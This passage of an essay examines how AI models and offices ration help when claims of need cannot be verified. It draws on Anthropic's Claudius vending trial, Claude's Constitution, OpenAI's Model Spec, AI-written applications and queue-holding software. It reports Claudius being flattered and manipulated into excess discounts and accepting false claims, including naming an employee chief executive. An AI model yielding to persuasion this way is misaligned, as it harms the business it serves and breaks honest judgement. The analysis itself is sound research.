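The manager was less strict than those figures suggest. It refused more than 100 requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Refunds also tripled and store credits doubled. To take an invented example, a shop that gave 100 discounts of $2 and 20 refunds of $10 would lose $400. If it then cut discounts to 20 but tripled refunds to 60, it would lose $640. An allocator therefore shouldn't judge itself by one kind of concession when claimants can ask for another. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have begun to make money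 in spite of its manager.

Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A second model is a poor check on a story if it receives the same story and is just as inclined to please. Anthropic gives more credit to set procedures. It had Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and always showed it what it had paid for its stock, which a customer can't change by being persuasive.

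Claudius was still easy to fool about things it didn't look up. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee claimed that an entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After a further suggestion, it announced that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Staff had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, and *Wall Street Journal* reporters who were new to the shop still found ways to get things free. The trial is even weaker evidence about real need, because a refused customer only went without a snack, and Anthropic didn't record who deserved a discount. It does show that a model can understand why a concession is unwise and still grant it to the next person who asks.

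### One answer for everyone who sends the message

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic wants Claude to treat claims like these. They accept that Claude usually can't verify what people say about themselves. For doubtful requests, they suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them.

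One of their cases is a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about medications and possible overdoses. Most people who write this may be telling the truth, but a few could be thinking of harming themselves. Suppose a full answer has a benefit of 1 for each ordinary sender and a harm of 50 for each sender in danger. A careful answer, with safety advice and fewer specifics, has a benefit of 0.9 and a harm of 20. The table compares both answers with a refusal, which counts as zero.

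| Response | 10 of 1,000 in danger | 50 of 1,000 in danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer | 990 − 500 = 490 | 950 − 2,500 = −1,550 |
| Careful answer | 891 − 200 = 691 | 855 − 1,000 = −145 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

If ten senders are in danger, the careful answer is best, but if 50 are, it is better to refuse. Claude needs some idea of who is likely to be writing, which the business that deploys it can supply, but it never has to decide whether this particular user is a nurse. Askell and colleagues think Claude should be more willing to answer if the business says Claude is working with intensive-care teams, and should probably decline if the business warns that users may be emotionally vulnerable.

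They add that a person who lies to get help is partly responsible for what follows. This is a reasonable view of blame, but it doesn't change the totals in the table, because someone in danger who lies about being a nurse can still die.

Treating responses as policies is like committing to a rule. Claude would treat everyone who sends the same words in the same setting the same way, so a more sincere user gains nothing by insisting. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they favour rules when a lack of firm commitments "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". Claudius and its discount codes are an example of this problem.

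The comparison with a committed rule also shows a gap. The table takes the mix of senders as given, but a known policy can change it. Suppose people hear that mentioning nursing works, and another 50 people in danger start doing so. The careful answer now brings ordinary senders a benefit of 891 and does 60 × 20 = 1,200 in harm. The total is −309, so the policy that was best for last month's senders is now worse than refusing. Claude therefore has to imagine the people who would send the message once they knew how it responds. Askell and colleagues warn that people use false credentials to get past Claude's limits, so Claude can include such people in the exercise.

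The exercise also doesn't ration anything. Claude can give all 1,000 senders the same careful answer, since one person's answer takes nothing from the others. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary, makes a similar point about a customer service assistant that is asked unrelated coding questions. A human representative would feel odd spending an hour on them, but that may matter less if a company could copy its representatives as easily as Claude can be copied.

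Appointments with a human can't be multiplied like this. If 40 users send the same plea for ten places, Claude might conclude from imagining all 40 that ten are genuine, but it still wouldn't know which ten. It could only draw lots or find out more. Askell and colleagues want Claude always to refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the business deploying it has instructed. Like the safety response that clinicians give to every suicidal statement, this help doesn't depend on how convincing the person's story is.

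### OpenAI's use of context

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public rules for models, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees the Model Spec as still a set of principles and rules of action, in contrast with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution.

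A new part of the Spec asks models to consider context carefully. It explains how past conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what someone intends (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Memory provides evidence about one person, rather than about the population that the 1,000 imagined senders represent. A model that remembers Dana's last three emergencies and how each turned out can give her a reason to protect her credibility, but it can't do that for a newcomer. Mowshowitz reads the new guidance as also warning against inferring too much from context.

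The Spec also warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which matters when people understate their need. If a user reports feeling fine but describes not sleeping for a week, the Spec's approach would be for the model to point out the mismatch and let the user reconsider, since the model might have misunderstood.

One rule in the Spec covers a claim that a model can't check. Even if someone describes a task as a simulation or a test, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. This is because unnecessary care wastes only a little effort, while carelessness may do irreversible damage if the task is real. The same reasoning supports believing a user who reports chest pain, at least when the response is advice to call an ambulance. It gives much less support to handing over the last appointment of the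 day, because a mistake would deprive someone else of it.

### Paying for speed, or giving it up

AI companies already let developers who build products on their models pay less for slower responses or more for faster ones. In 2024 both OpenAI and Anthropic introduced a half-price service for work that could wait up to 24 hours. In 2025 OpenAI added a more expensive one for customers who wanted faster, steadier responses.

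Suppose a job costs $20 to run immediately and $10 to run overnight. A developer who pays $20 shows that avoiding the delay is worth more than $10 to them, without having to describe their deadline. As with other prices, though, a charity that has an urgent job but can't afford $20 will choose the overnight service, just like a hobbyist who is in no hurry.

A monthly subscription reveals less about urgency than a price for each request, because subscribers pay before they know what will come up and then pay nothing extra for any question, trivial or grave. Usage limits restore some of the incentive to be selective. In November 2025, OpenAI's coding tool Codex began offering people who had used 90% of their five-hour allowance a smaller model that allowed up to four times as much use. Each task given to the large model then uses allowance that could cover up to four tasks on the small one,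 so a sensible user keeps the large model for work that needs it. The allowance works like the flags in the earlier example, but the user doesn't have to claim anything.

Some users also give up speed for a better answer. Since September 2025, paying ChatGPT users have been able to set how long a reasoning model thinks. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard and light settings after observing that users preferred faster responses. If most people dislike waiting, few will choose a slow, thorough option for a trivial question, so the delay will partly sort users by itself. But it selects for people who want depth and can wait. Someone with chest pain wants a good answer at once, so a service that offered its best model only after a delay would fail them.

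### When a tailored letter takes no effort

Written applications used to take time, so a careful one was some evidence of interest or ability. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied how AI writing tools changed this in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), using data from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. They used a language model to measure how closely each application was tailored to the job advertised. Employers were willing to pay substantially more for workers who sent tailored applications before the tools arrived, but not afterwards.

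Galdin and Silbert then fitted a model of the market in which workers put effort into their applications, which give employers a noisy indication of ability. They used it to simulate what would happen if written applications gave employers no information. Employers would hire workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These hiring figures are simulation estimates, but the fall in what employers would pay for tailoring comes from the site's own data.

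The result is a warning for any assistant that judges need by the quality of a plea. Spence's signals depend on a difference in effort, and an agent that writes equally good letters for everyone removes that difference.

For claims of need, though, the old signal was often worse than the one on Freelancer.com, where people who wrote good job applications tended to be better workers. The American office closures showed that people who complete a long benefits form without help aren't necessarily the ones who most need the benefit. An agent that fills in the form could bring back applicants whom the paperwork had kept out.

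In the earlier example of the tedious form, four of the ten urgent users were too ill to finish it, and the other six kept 54 between them. If agents complete the form for everybody, all 100 users apply and a lottery among them yields 19, so the form was better when users had to complete it themselves, even though it shut out four people.

Instead of drawing lots, the assistant could check every claim. If its checks are accurate, it finds all ten urgent users, including the four who were too ill to fill in the form, and the total is 100 minus the effort of 100 checks. This is better than the form if each check takes less than 0.46 on the same scale. So the agents move the work from claimants to the allocator. That may be an improvement when the allocator can look up a delivery or an appointment, but it is a clear loss when someone claims to be in despair.

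Agents might also help honest users prove their need by finding and attaching an eviction notice or pharmacy record within seconds, when the person alone might have given up. But an agent could forge such a record just as quickly, so an office should prefer records it can confirm with the court or pharmacy that issued them.

### Software that waits in line

Waiting is also becoming less effective as an ordeal. Since 2020, some Google phones have been able to wait on hold and alert the owner when a person answers.

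Suppose a benefits office can answer ten calls an hour but gets six urgent and 30 routine ones. Urgent callers will hold for hours, but routine callers give up after about 20 minutes. The wait settles at around 20 minutes, and each hour the office answers all six urgent callers and four routine ones. If everyone has software to hold for them, nobody gives up. Then only one in six answered calls is urgent, which is fewer than two an hour, and the line grows by 26 calls every hour. An urgent caller whose phone is too old to run the software has to stay on the line for the whole wait.

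Software can also help people resell places in a queue. In Britain, resellers used bots to book driving tests as soon as places appeared, then sold them to learners for several times the official fee of £62. Learners who could pay no longer had to wait, and the extra money went to the resellers instead of paying for more examiners. In November 2025 the government announced that only learners would be able to book. Tying each place to a named person stops resale, but a learner's own agent can still check constantly for cancellations.

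A benefits or complaints office can use its own records to find out whether AI is adding weak claims or sound ones that paperwork used to deter. Suppose an office received 1,000 complaints a month and upheld 400 before AI writing tools spread, and now receives 1,600. If it now upholds 430, only 5% of the extra complaints were sound, and the effort of writing had mostly deterred people with weak cases. If it upholds 640, the extra complaints were as sound as the old ones, and the effort had been deterring people with good cases. The comparison works only if officials apply the same standard as before, which may be difficult with 60% more complaints to handle. If they reject more just to keep up, the figures will understate how many of the extra complaints were sound.
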